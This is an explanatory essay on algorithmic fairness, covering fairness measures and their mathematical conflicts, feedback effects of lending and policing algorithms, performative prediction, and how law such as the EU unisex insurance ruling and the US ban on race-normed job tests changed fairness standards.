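# How Law, Money and Public Pressure Change What Counts as Fair Output from a Deployed Algorithm

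## What "fair output" means and how a deployed system is tied to its surroundings

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research and public argument about when an automated score, ranking or decision treats people fairly. Banks use algorithms to screen loan applicants, employers to sort CVs, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and insurers to set prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats fairness as the ordinary moral notion, about which people disagree, applied to a new way of deciding. Computer scientists have added formulas, mostly since the mid-2010s, that compare a system's results across groups such as men and women. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review of 45 software engineering papers, found that formal and statistical measures account for about half of the work.

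Whether a system's output counts as fair can change even when the output stays the same, as happened with car insurance in the European Union. In an example from the European Commission's *Factsheet* (2012), two 18-year-olds, John and Mary, drive the same type of car, but John pays 1,200 euros a year for insurance and Mary pays 900. EU law had let member states permit such differences if accurate actuarial and statistical data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer organisation and two individuals challenged Belgium's version of the rule. On 1 March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012, according to the case summary in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU* entry.

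So an insurer could lawfully sell John and Mary new contracts at 1,200 and 900 euros on 20 December 2012, but not a day later. The fairness standard had changed, while the accident statistics had not. A fairness standard is the test that those with power over a system apply to its output at a given time, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula. The old standard required price differences between the sexes to follow the statistics. Under the new one, insurers may not use sex to set the price at all.

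### Counting mistakes by group

A fairness measure, which is narrower than a standard, is a formula that compares a system's output or errors across groups. Most measures start from a confusion matrix, a small table that sorts people by the system's prediction and the actual outcome. In an invented example, a lender's system scores 600 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B, and flags those it predicts are likely to default.

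| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, flagged | 210 | 210 |
| Would default, not flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Would repay, flagged | 140 | 140 |
| Would repay, not flagged | 160 | 560 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these cells.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all who would default ÷ everyone | 50% | 30% |
| Share flagged | all flagged ÷ everyone | 58% | 35% |
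| True positive rate | defaulters flagged ÷ all who would default | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all who would repay | 47% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 40% | 40% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 23% | 14% |

Statistical parity requires the system to flag equal shares of each group, and here it fails. Predictive parity requires flags to be right equally often in every group, which is the same as equal false discovery rates. It holds here, because 60% of flags are right in both groups. The system falls far short of equal false positive rates, since a creditworthy person in group A is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B.

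The last three rows of the table count the same 140 mistakes per group and differ only in what they divide by. People often confuse them; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, defines the false positive rate as wrong flags out of all flags, which is the false discovery rate. The definitions here follow *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which grew out of the dispute over racial bias in COMPAS, an American criminal risk score.

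### Why the measures conflict

It is tempting to think that a better engineer could satisfy all the measures at once. Chouldechova showed that the obstacle is arithmetic. Write p for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flags that are right, and TPR for the true positive rate. Then, in any group:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The number of correct flags is the number of people with the outcome times TPR. For each correct flag there are, on average, (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the number of people without the outcome gives the false positive rate. The rate therefore includes the ratio p / (1 − p), which is the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it.

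In the lender's case, both groups have a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.7. For the group with a base rate of 50%, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 47%. For the group with a base rate of 30%, it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 20%. Since PPV and TPR are the same for both groups, the gap comes entirely from the base rates. Only equal base rates or perfect prediction would remove it, and real systems rarely have either.

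The lender could still equalize the false positive rates, but each way of doing so has a drawback. To lower group A's rate to 20% while keeping flags right 60% of the time, the system would have to catch only 30% of group A's defaulters instead of 70%. Better data on group A might allow the system to catch 70% with fewer mistakes, but a flag would then be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, which would break predictive parity. Or the lender could raise group B's rate to 47%, wrongly flagging about 327 of its creditworthy members instead of 140. This is known as levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

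The identity shows how the measures trade off against each other, but it gives the lender no reason to prefer one. A creditworthy applicant in group A has good reason to care about the false positive rate, because it is her chance of being wrongly refused. A loan officer also has good reason to care about predictive parity, since without it the same flag means different things for different people. The principle that like cases deserve like treatment does not help because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, both sides can invoke it. They disagree about whether people are alike when they have the same outcome or when they have the same score. How the flag is used also matters, since extra false positives in one group look unjust if a flag leads to jail, but much less so if it leads to an offer of help.

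There may still be a right answer. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that one statistical condition is necessary for fairness, namely that each risk score should match the actual frequency of the outcome in every group. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman treats unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness itself. But these are moral arguments. In the paper that contains the identity, Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

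Law restricts the choice further. In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as a lender would if it set a stricter cut-off for women than for men. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A lender that refused everyone below a certain income might face such a claim, even though its rule mentions neither race nor sex. Repairing one problem can create the other. Separate cut-offs for each group are an obvious way to equalise false positive rates, but Green (2021) notes in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that setting a separate criminal risk score threshold for Black defendants would in many cases break the law on disparate treatment.

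### The system inside its environment

A confusion matrix describes one system, one population and one period. It leaves out where the standard came from and what people did after they got their scores. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 310 articles and found that in almost all the engineering work, researchers treated such results as permanent. They showed that a method was fair on old data, sometimes US census data from the 1990s, and then recommended it for future use.

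Dolata and colleagues' own account has four parts, which they illustrate with a score for deciding on early release from prison. The social component is the judges, prison staff, lawyers and inmates, along with the rules they work under. The technical component is the prediction software. Information, meaning the records and models, links the two. The fourth part is the environment, the wider social, economic and legal setting. The parts adapt to each other, as staff develop new habits around the software and engineers retrain it on the staff's decisions. Dolata and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can predict fairer decisions from fairer software output alone.

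The environment supplies the system with a notion of fairness, and that notion may change. The environment also reacts to the system's output, and those reactions can become new input data, which creates a feedback loop. In the prison example, a high score leads to a longer sentence, which lowers the person's later income. A system that uses income as a predictor then gives that person a higher score. Dolata and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that automated decisions can over time alter what a society considers fair. They propose this as a topic for research and have not measured it. Their account is best read as a guide to which connections to study, since it doesn't estimate how strong any of them are.

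European insurance is an unusually clear case of law changing what counts as fair, because a new standard barring prices based on sex took effect on a set date. Insurers typically responded by just deleting sex from the pricing formula. In *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?*, Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2016) used a car insurer's data to compare this approach with a benchmark that removes the direct effect of sex without letting other variables stand in for it. They found that deletion alone probably leaves proxy effects for younger and older drivers, meaning that other variables still partly stand in for sex, as a postcode can for race.

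Prices did not converge either, at least in Britain. According to figures from a price comparison site in *Men pay 27% more for car insurance despite EU gender rules*, the average policy in January 2013 cost about £592 for a man and £494 for a woman, a gap of almost 20%. By summer 2017 the figures were £821 and £649. Proxies may explain part of the gap. Men may also have differed from women in the cars they drove, the miles they covered or the claims they made, all of which insurers could still use. Averages alone cannot separate these explanations.

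### Judging the whole decision

If so much depends on the surroundings, the software may be the wrong thing to judge. Green argues this with a thought experiment about a perfectly accurate risk score for defendants awaiting trial, with a false positive rate of zero in every group. If past and present discrimination has left Black defendants in conditions that make reoffending more likely, the score would jail them at a higher rate, even though every comparison of errors would come out equal. Green calls analysis that stops at the decision point "formal algorithmic fairness" and proposes "substantive algorithmic fairness", which also looks upstream and downstream of the decision. Upstream, reformers can reduce the inequalities that make base rates differ. Downstream, they can reduce the harm an unfavorable score does to the person who gets it. For college admissions, that would mean fairer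 school funding and more ways to a comfortable life without a degree.

Green presents this as an escape from the incompatibility of the measures, which overstates it a little. The identity still holds while base rates differ. The reforms would change how much depends on it, or eventually the base rates themselves, but a lender or a court has to decide next week's cases with current base rates. Green accepts that many of the reforms will be out of reach in the short term, and reserves formal methods for cases where neither the data nor the decision involves a social hierarchy. Despite these objections, the thought experiment shows that a system can pass every comparison of error rates and still add to an injustice.

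In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist and co-author of a textbook on fair machine learning, now thinks that fairness belongs to the whole organisation that makes a decision, and that looking for it in the software's statistics is a category error. The main example is the track record of hiring software. Vendors advertise bias audits, in which the operator or an outside party measures a system's results by group, but as far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let independent testers check whether its product can predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same recording much higher scores after testers digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. An audit of group differences can miss this kind of failure completely, because even a tool that rejected applicants by coin toss would satisfy statistical parity and have equal error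 rates for every group.

There is also evidence that people's responses to a score can matter more than the score. When Kentucky brought risk assessment into bail decisions, white defendants gained more than Black defendants. Testing the score alone could not have revealed the cause, which research cited by Narayanan traced to geography. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practice more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, while within any one county both groups saw similar increases in release.

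Dropping the formulas would mean losing a lot. Central, automated decisions are much easier to measure than thousands of scattered human ones, and the measurements gave journalists and civil rights groups something definite to publish. Narayanan credits that pressure with a few real corrections, including Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased CV screener. Defenders of formulas, whom Green quotes, add that using numbers makes an institution state a trade-off it would otherwise make without telling anyone. An operator's claim that its system has improved is also hard to contradict without before-and-after figures.

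Narayanan argues that fairness measures should be used as diagnostics, to show that a decision process may be discriminating, and never as constraints for engineers to satisfy. That works well for investigators but is harder for regulators, who need a test that an operator can clearly fail. Regulators will probably keep turning diagnostics into targets for that reason.

### Three kinds of change

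When people say that a system "became unfair", they may be describing quite different events.

The output may have changed while the standard stayed the same. This can happen when engineers rewrite the formula, or when the system learns from new data and produces a result nobody intended. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of algorithms in moving markets, cites an example of the latter in search advertising. Certain adverts appeared more often after searches for Black names because the algorithm learned more slowly where it had less data, and the disparity faded as the data accumulated.

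The population can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose the lender's system continues to catch 70% of group A's defaulters and wrongly flag 47% of its creditworthy members, but group A's base rate falls from 50% to 30%. The share of its flags that are correct then drops from 60% to 39%, and an audit would find a breach of predictive parity. A change in who uses a system can have a similar effect. *Fairness Drift* also reports that Airbnb's pricing algorithm narrowed the revenue gap between the white and Black hosts who adopted it, but the gap among all hosts widened because fewer Black hosts adopted it.

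Finally, the standard itself may change, as it did for insurers on 21 December 2012. In practice the three kinds of change occur together, since a new standard usually makes somebody rewrite the formula, and customers then respond to the new prices. Separating them is still useful because a remedy for one can be useless against another. For example, retraining can correct for a changed population but doesn't help a lender predict which measure a court will adopt next year.

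A changed standard is not necessarily a better one. The standard in force reflects what the people with power over a system accept as fair. They can be wrong, no matter when the rule was made or how many people support it. Narayanan holds that democratic politics, including public argument, should decide how much disparity to accept. That is a plausible view of who should decide, but democratic decisions can still be bad.

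On the day the insurance ruling took effect, Jo Swinson, the British minister for consumer affairs and equalities, called the change "disappointing" in the government's announcement, *New rules for insurance*, and warned that it could hit young women drivers particularly hard. Under the old rule John could complain that he was paying for other young men's crashes, and under the new one Mary could complain that she was paying for them too. Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade association, says in *Reaction to European gender ruling* (2012) that the judges objected to an exemption with no end date and never considered whether the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights required equal prices for men and women. If that is right, the court did not weigh John's complaint against Mary's.

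## How decisions change the people and the opinions they are later judged by

Unlike the EU's new insurance standard, which took effect in December 2012 without any change in the drivers, a fixed standard can cover people who are changed by the decisions made about them. A loan can repair a borrower's finances or ruin them, and a patrol adds to the crime records of the street it visits. A lender or police force that checks its system only against last year's data will miss both effects.

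### When a loan hurts the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what one round of lending does to credit scores. In their simulations a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150, while a refusal leaves the score alone. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is zero at p = 2/3. A borrower with a 0.7 chance of repaying gains 7.5 points on average, and one with a 0.6 chance loses 15.

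The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only when p, the probability of repayment, is above 0.8. People with p between 2/3 and 0.8 would therefore gain from loans that a profit-seeking bank refuses, and a rule that makes the bank lend more could help them. One candidate is statistical parity, which here means lending to the same share of each group.

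Whether the extra lending helps depends on how far it goes. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 applicants in group A have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. In group B, 80 have a 90% chance and 20 have a 50% chance. Without the parity rule, the bank lends only to applicants with a 90% chance, who make up 20% of A and 80% of B, and A's average score rises by 10.5 points. Under the rule, the bank must lend to the same share of each group, and it picks the most profitable share. Raising that share adds good borrowers from B but also riskier ones from A, so the most profitable share depends on how many of the applicants belong to A.

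| A's share of all applicants | Most profitable common rate | New borrowers per 100 members of A | Average change in A's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 20% | none | +10.5 |
| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | 40% | 20 with a 70% chance | +12 |
| Less than 1/4 | 80% | 20 with a 70% chance, 40 with a 50% chance | −3 |

The same rule has no effect on A, helps it or harms it, depending on the row, even though A's members have the same prospects in every row. In the top row, the bank complies by refusing most of B's good borrowers, which is levelling down. In the bottom row, lending to B is so profitable that the bank accepts losses on A to continue it, and the defaults lower A's scores. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to A at B's usual rate would lower A's average score, statistical parity harms A whenever A is a small enough part of the population.

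Liu and colleagues then ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a population 18% Black and 82% white. Equal lending rates lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times the profit. At the higher loss, the bank needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lends too cautiously to cause a decline. Equality of opportunity, which requires equal lending rates only among people who would repay, caused no decline in either setting. It can cause one in other populations, and can even lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

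The unconstrained bank looks harmless in the model because Liu and colleagues assume that the ratio of loss from default to gain from repayment is higher for the bank than for the borrower. That may not hold for a lender that collects heavy fees or can seize the borrower's car, so the result is not a general case against fairness rules. The rules also do more good when the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, because it then starts out making that group too few loans.

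Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximising the group's expected gain in score while capping the bank's lost profit. In the invented example, if the cap were high enough, the bank would lend to 40% of A regardless of A's share of the applicants, and B could keep its 80% lending rate. This approach requires knowing how a loan affects people at each level of risk. A regulator can check lending rates from the bank's files, but would have to take the 75 and the 150 from a model.

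### When patrols produce the evidence

The bank in this model knows each applicant's chance of repaying, but police forces have to estimate crime from records, many of which come from their own patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the consequences for a district with two areas and one officer.

One model of police patrols uses an urn that holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each morning the police draw a ball, put it back, and send an officer to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour. Later draws therefore depend on what earlier patrols found. Crime in the area without a patrol adds no balls to the urn, however much of it there is.

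If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols is random rather than an even split, and its distribution depends only on the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If instead a visit to A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance, in the long run every patrol goes to B. Its slightly higher yield leads to more visits, which produce more records, which lead to still more visits. With no patrols going to A, nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

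Discarding some of the records can correct for uneven patrols. Suppose area A gets a share a of the patrols and area B gets the remaining share, b. The chance that a given day adds a record from A is a times A's crime rate. The police discard each new record from A with probability a and each new record from B with probability b. They therefore keep A's records with probability b and B's with probability a. Records from A accumulate at a × b × A's crime rate, and records from B at b × a × B's crime rate. The patrol shares cancel, so the ratio of records equals the ratio of crime rates. For example, if A gets 90% of patrols and the areas have equal crime rates, A will produce nine records for every one from B, and dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's makes the counts equal.

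Ensign and colleagues tested this correction on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. A proportional allocation would have sent 61% of patrols to the area with the most recorded incidents and 39% to a randomly chosen one. The plain urn model eventually sent every patrol to the first area, while the corrected model settled near 61%. They also filtered the input to PredPol, a commercial program, without changing the program itself. Over 300 simulated years, the unfiltered allocations varied wildly from run to run and did not converge to the right share. With filtering, the allocations stayed around that share, though with a lot of noise.

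The feedback loop is more severe when more of the data comes from patrols. Residents also report crimes, regardless of where officers are patrolling. If patrol records and residents' reports have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the 10% and 11% example, compared with a proportional share of 52.4%. This error is small compared with sending B 100% of patrols, but it grows with the difference in crime rates and was still plainly visible in the Oakland simulations.

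All this assumes that patrols and residents both record crime at its true rate. If officers in one area write up behaviour they would ignore in the other, discarding records in proportion to patrols leaves that bias in place. Ensign and colleagues accept that their remedy might then fail. They also assume that an area with 61% of the crime should get 61% of the police. That is a fairness standard, and residents who see patrols as a burden may well reject it.

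### Predictions that change what they predict

Lending and policing are both cases of performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome being predicted. Sociologists had studied the idea in finance well before computer scientists gave it a formal definition in 2020. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the well-known example of an options-pricing formula that "made itself true" as traders began to use it.

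Suppose a lender charges more when it expects more defaults, and the higher charges push some borrowers into default, so that the actual default rate is 6% plus half the forecast. The lender starts with a forecast of 10%, and 11% of borrowers default. It retrains on that result and forecasts 11%, and 11.5% default. The next round gives 11.75%, and the default rate approaches 12% with further retraining. A forecast of 12% produces a default rate of 12%, so retraining no longer changes the forecast. The model is then performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its own use generates.

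Retraining converges here because each extra point in the forecast adds only half a point to defaults. If the actual rate were 1% plus 1.2 times the forecast, a forecast of 10% would produce 13%, then 16.6%, and the rate would keep climbing until something outside the model stopped it. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the formal theory in 2020, proved a general condition. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

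ε < γ / β

where ε is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and β is how fast the slope of the loss can change. In the lender's case, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is simply that ε is below 1. People must respond to the model less than one for one.

A stable point need not be a good one. The policing urn has one in which every patrol goes to B and every record comes from B. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can match the outcomes it shapes and still have the largest possible error. For example, if whatever repayment rate a bank announced came true, announcing 50% would make half its borrowers repay. That forecast would be right on average but as uninformative as possible about any one borrower. Announcing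 0% or 100% would be perfectly accurate, so accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer that everyone repays rather than defaults, even though the difference matters greatly to the borrowers.

### What the simulations of 2025 and 2026 add

Like the police, lenders miss some outcomes, since they never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. This can make a fairness measure useless. A lender that tests for equality of opportunity using only the people it accepted will find that it accepted 100% of the creditworthy applicants in every group, because the sample excludes everyone it refused. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove this and then measure the effect in a simulated loan market. When programs were checked for fairness only on accepted applicants, the share of creditworthy people who received loans ended up differing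 between groups by 30 to 41 percentage points. The gap was 38 points for a program designed only to maximize profit, so the checks made almost no difference.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that predicts the missing outcomes and rewards the lender for accepting a wider range of people, which provides more data for the predictions. It cut the gap to 3 points, compared with 5 for a program that could see everyone's true outcome. But the lender made less money. Starting from 1,000 units of capital, it finished with about 1,246 under the new method and 1,625 under the program that ignored fairness. The method's guarantee also requires that anyone the lender might refuse had some chance of acceptance earlier on. In practice, that means occasionally lending to people who will probably default, which lowers their scores in Liu and colleagues' model. A version that always refused the least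 promising applicants still held the gap to 5 points.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) follows the process for much longer. It simulates a lending market of 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on American income data. Borrowers who repay grow richer, and a group applies more often if it is wealthier or has recently had loans approved. The lender learns by trial and error, taking applicants' reactions into account. The paper compares a lender that pursued only profit with one that also had to avoid gaps in lending rates among creditworthy applicants, and with one that had to avoid gaps in the groups' average wealth.

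| The lender's aim | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Growth of men's wealth relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 times |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 times |
| Profit and equal wealth | 4.91 | 46.5 | 1.05 times |

The equal opportunity rule changed very little because the lender met it early on and was not restricted by it afterward. The rule covers only people who apply, and women gradually stopped applying. Men, who started richer, filed about four times as many applications and received about four times as many loans per person. The wealth rule continued to have an effect because the wealth gap would otherwise have reopened.

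These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a default does the borrower no harm. The 150-point penalty in Liu and colleagues' model is zero here, so no loan can hurt anyone and a rule that spreads loans widely is bound to look good. The result also depends on how the lender learns. Under the same wealth rule, an ordinary learning method that ignored applicants' reactions overshot, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's. The simulation is therefore good evidence that equal treatment of applicants can coexist with a widening gap, but much weaker evidence that an equal-wealth rule would be safe for real borrowers.

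In a simulation where applicants returned with new credit scores, a lender could sometimes give fairness more weight without losing money, contrary to the usual assumption in these debates. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) used 500,000 simulated applicants drawn from American credit data. The lender's fairness weight ranged from 0, where it minimised only its own losses, to 1, where it tried only to lower the refusal rate of the worse-off group. A default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. When repayment added 37.5 points, any weight below about 0.09 could be replaced by a higher one that left neither the lender nor the worse-off group worse off and at least one of them better off. That threshold rose to 0.19 when repayment added 75 points and to 0.27 when it added 150.

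Lending to an applicant just below the bank's break-even point costs it almost nothing on average, and those who repay return as better customers. But Valdrighi and colleagues count only the lender's losses on returning applicants, not those from the first round. This omission hardly matters close to break-even, but it matters more for the largest figure, where the cut-off for Black applicants falls from a score of about 655 to about 550. A lender adding up both rounds would probably lower the cut-off less. The benefit also disappeared under a standard that requires equal refusal rates, because the lender met it partly by refusing more white applicants, who were the large majority.

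In one version of the same simulations, scores could only fall, so extra lending could only do harm, yet the lender's accuracy improved. Borrowers defaulted and their scores dropped, so the lender was more often right when it next refused them. An audit that tracked only error rates would have shown the improvement and missed the harm.

The models above start with groups that already differ, but *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) starts with two identical ones. A college with room for 30% of the population admits the better-qualified first and treats both groups alike. Those it admits have a 90% chance of being well qualified in the next generation. Gaps between the groups open by luck and then close again, though they can be large in small populations. The gap becomes permanent when Pokharel and colleagues give people in the leading group who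 miss out on college an extra 3% chance of becoming well qualified, as they might have through better-connected friends. By their equations, the leading group settles at about 35% well qualified and the other at about 20%, even though the college's decisions pass the same fairness test in every generation. With an extra chance of 15% or more, the trailing group drops out of college altogether. The model cannot show how large this advantage is in reality, but in the model a small one is enough to make the gap permanent.

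### Do decisions change what people consider fair?

The feedback described so far works through money, records and qualifications. It could also work through opinion if living with algorithms changes what people consider fair, as Dolata and colleagues suggested but did not test. There is little evidence on this because researchers have mostly asked people to judge an invented system on a single occasion, which can show what they prefer but not whether their views change.

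People's preferences among fairness measures are also unsettled. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked online participants to choose between pairs of algorithms and worked out which measure best explained their choices. Statistical parity did so for both crime prediction and skin cancer detection. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, Harrison and colleagues (2020) asked 502 online workers to compare models for granting bail. These participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but no preference was overwhelming, and a sizeable minority strongly favoured the other side of every trade-off. The studies offered different choices, so they do not contradict each other, but together they make it hard to defend any one measure as the public's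 choice.

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than that of telling them the algorithm was heavily biased against some groups. If the finding carries over to real decisions, a system could gain or lose public support by changing whom it favours. Its operator would then be wrong to treat approval from the people it accepted as a sign that the system met a fairness standard.

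The best evidence that exposure itself changes judgement comes from experiments on bias. *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, in which people who worked with a biased AI system became more biased themselves, and more so than people who worked with other humans. But participants judged things such as whether a set of faces looked sad or who was likely to be a financial manager. Someone might absorb a stereotype about managers and still hold the same view on how a bank should treat applicants. To show that algorithms shift fairness standards, researchers would need to follow the same people for years, before and after a real system arrived, and compare them with people who never encountered it.

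### What the models hold fixed

In all of these models, the fairness test is set before the first decision and never changes. The bank obeys the same parity rule throughout, and the police always aim for patrols in proportion to crime. None of the models includes a regulator who repeals the rule, a campaigner who publishes the patrol map, or a new owner who decides that the fairness target costs too much.

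Legal change is a particular problem for the idea of a stable point. Retraining leaves such a point unchanged, but a court ruling can move it, as European insurers found when they lost the right to price by sex. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* concludes that institutions should stay continuously engaged with their systems instead of looking for an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues modelled a single round for a related reason. Designers usually know when they will next review a system, and over longer periods changes in the wider economy may outweigh the effect of the lending rule.

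In Palit and colleagues' simulation, a profit-seeking lender operated for 3,000 episodes without facing a lawsuit, while men's wealth grew more than four times as fast as women's. Adding even a crude model of outside pressure, in which a wide enough gap triggers a lawsuit, could change the results.

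## Job selection in the United States: adjusted test scores, bias audits and disparate impact, 1978-2026

An American employer whose selection method passes one group much more often than another may have to justify the method in court. The Supreme Court set this rule in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. At its power station in North Carolina, Duke Power had kept Black workers in the lowest-paid department. It had already required a high school diploma for the better departments, although white employees who had joined earlier without one did the same jobs satisfactorily. Statewide, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. On 2 July 1965, the day the job discrimination provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company added two aptitude tests.

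The justices ruled unanimously that good intentions were no defence. They called such requirements "built-in headwinds" (Burrows, 2026, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*) and held that the company had to show that the requirements measured ability to do the job. The legal doctrine of disparate impact began with this ruling.

*Griggs* left open how large a gap had to be before it mattered. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, agreed on a threshold. Their guideline, quoted in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer hires 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates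 is 0.67, which is below 0.8, so the employer should expect to have to show that its test predicts performance.

The guideline is a loose form of statistical parity, and the EEOC calls it "merely a rule of thumb". It ignores sample size, so an employer that hires three of five white applicants and two of five Black applicants gets the same 0.67, although a single decision accounts for the gap. It also compares only pass rates. If 98% of one group and 80% of another pass a background check, the ratio is 0.82, which is above the threshold, but the second group fails ten times as often. The employer in the first example could reach 0.8 by hiring 48 Black applicants, or by levelling down and hiring only 50 white applicants.

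### A test scored by race

The US Employment Service, a network of state job offices under the Labor Department, had used the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of 12 short tests, since the 1940s. In the early 1980s the service began encouraging states to use the tests for almost every kind of job, based on new research that pooled hundreds of older studies. Offices would test applicants and refer the highest scorers to employers.

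Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, so the typical Black applicant was at about the 16th percentile of the white distribution. If the service had referred people strictly by score, employers would have received very few Black candidates and failed the four-fifths guideline. The service therefore converted each raw score to a percentile within the applicant's own group: Black, Hispanic or "other", which included white and Asian applicants. The Labor Department's conversion tables gave these results for a raw score of 300.

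| Jobs | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinists, toolmakers and similar | 79 | 62 | 39 |
| Accountants, nurses and similar | 87 | 74 | 47 |

Three applicants for accounting jobs who gave identical answers could therefore receive percentile scores of 87, 74 and 47. Employers usually saw only the percentile.

In 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, told the service that this was unlawful racial discrimination. The Labor Department disagreed. The two departments agreed that the service would not expand the programme until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had studied it.

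### The committee's case for adjustment

The committee's 1989 report, *Fairness in Employment Testing*, concluded that the test predicted job performance only modestly, with a correlation of about 0.3 between scores and supervisors' ratings. It also found that the gap between Black and white workers was about a third of a standard deviation in job performance, much smaller than the gap in test scores.

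An invented example with similar figures shows why that matters. Suppose the correlation is 0.3, Black applicants score one standard deviation lower on average than white applicants, and a given score predicts the same performance for everyone. The average gap in performance is then 0.3 × 1, or 0.3 standard deviations. An office refers everybody who scores above the white average. A good worker, in this example, is anyone who would perform better than the average white applicant.

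| | White applicants | Black applicants, raw scores | Black applicants, percentiles within group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share referred | 50% | 16% | 50% |
| Good workers the office fails to refer | 40% | 77% | 38% |
| Good workers as a share of those referred | 60% | 56% | 47% |

If the office refers workers by raw score, the Black and white workers it refers are nearly equally likely to do the job well, but it turns away good Black workers almost twice as often as good white ones. Using percentiles within each group removes that gap, but the referred workers in the two groups are then no longer equally likely to do well. The committee encountered this conflict almost thirty years before Chouldechova found it in criminal risk scores.

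The committee sided with the good workers who were losing referrals. It argued that an imperfect test's mistakes fall more heavily on whichever group has the lower average score. It did not think the test was biased in the usual sense, since a given score predicted about the same performance for Black and white workers, or slightly overpredicted it for Black workers. It recommended that the service keep adjusting scores for Black and Hispanic applicants and also tell employers how likely each applicant was to perform above average.

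One objection to the adjustment is that it does nothing for a white applicant with a low score, who runs the same risk of a mistaken rejection as a Black applicant with that score. The committee's figures could not settle whether to compare people by performance or by score, and Congress soon decided the question itself.

### The 1991 ban

Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results" of job tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Labor Department, which had proposed in 1990 to suspend the test, told states to stop converting scores by race.

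The same Act wrote disparate impact into the statute, after a 1989 Supreme Court decision had made such cases harder to win. Employers therefore still had to justify a gap, but they could no longer rescore the test, which was the quickest way to close one. An employer with a ratio of 0.67 could defend its test, find a better one or drop it.

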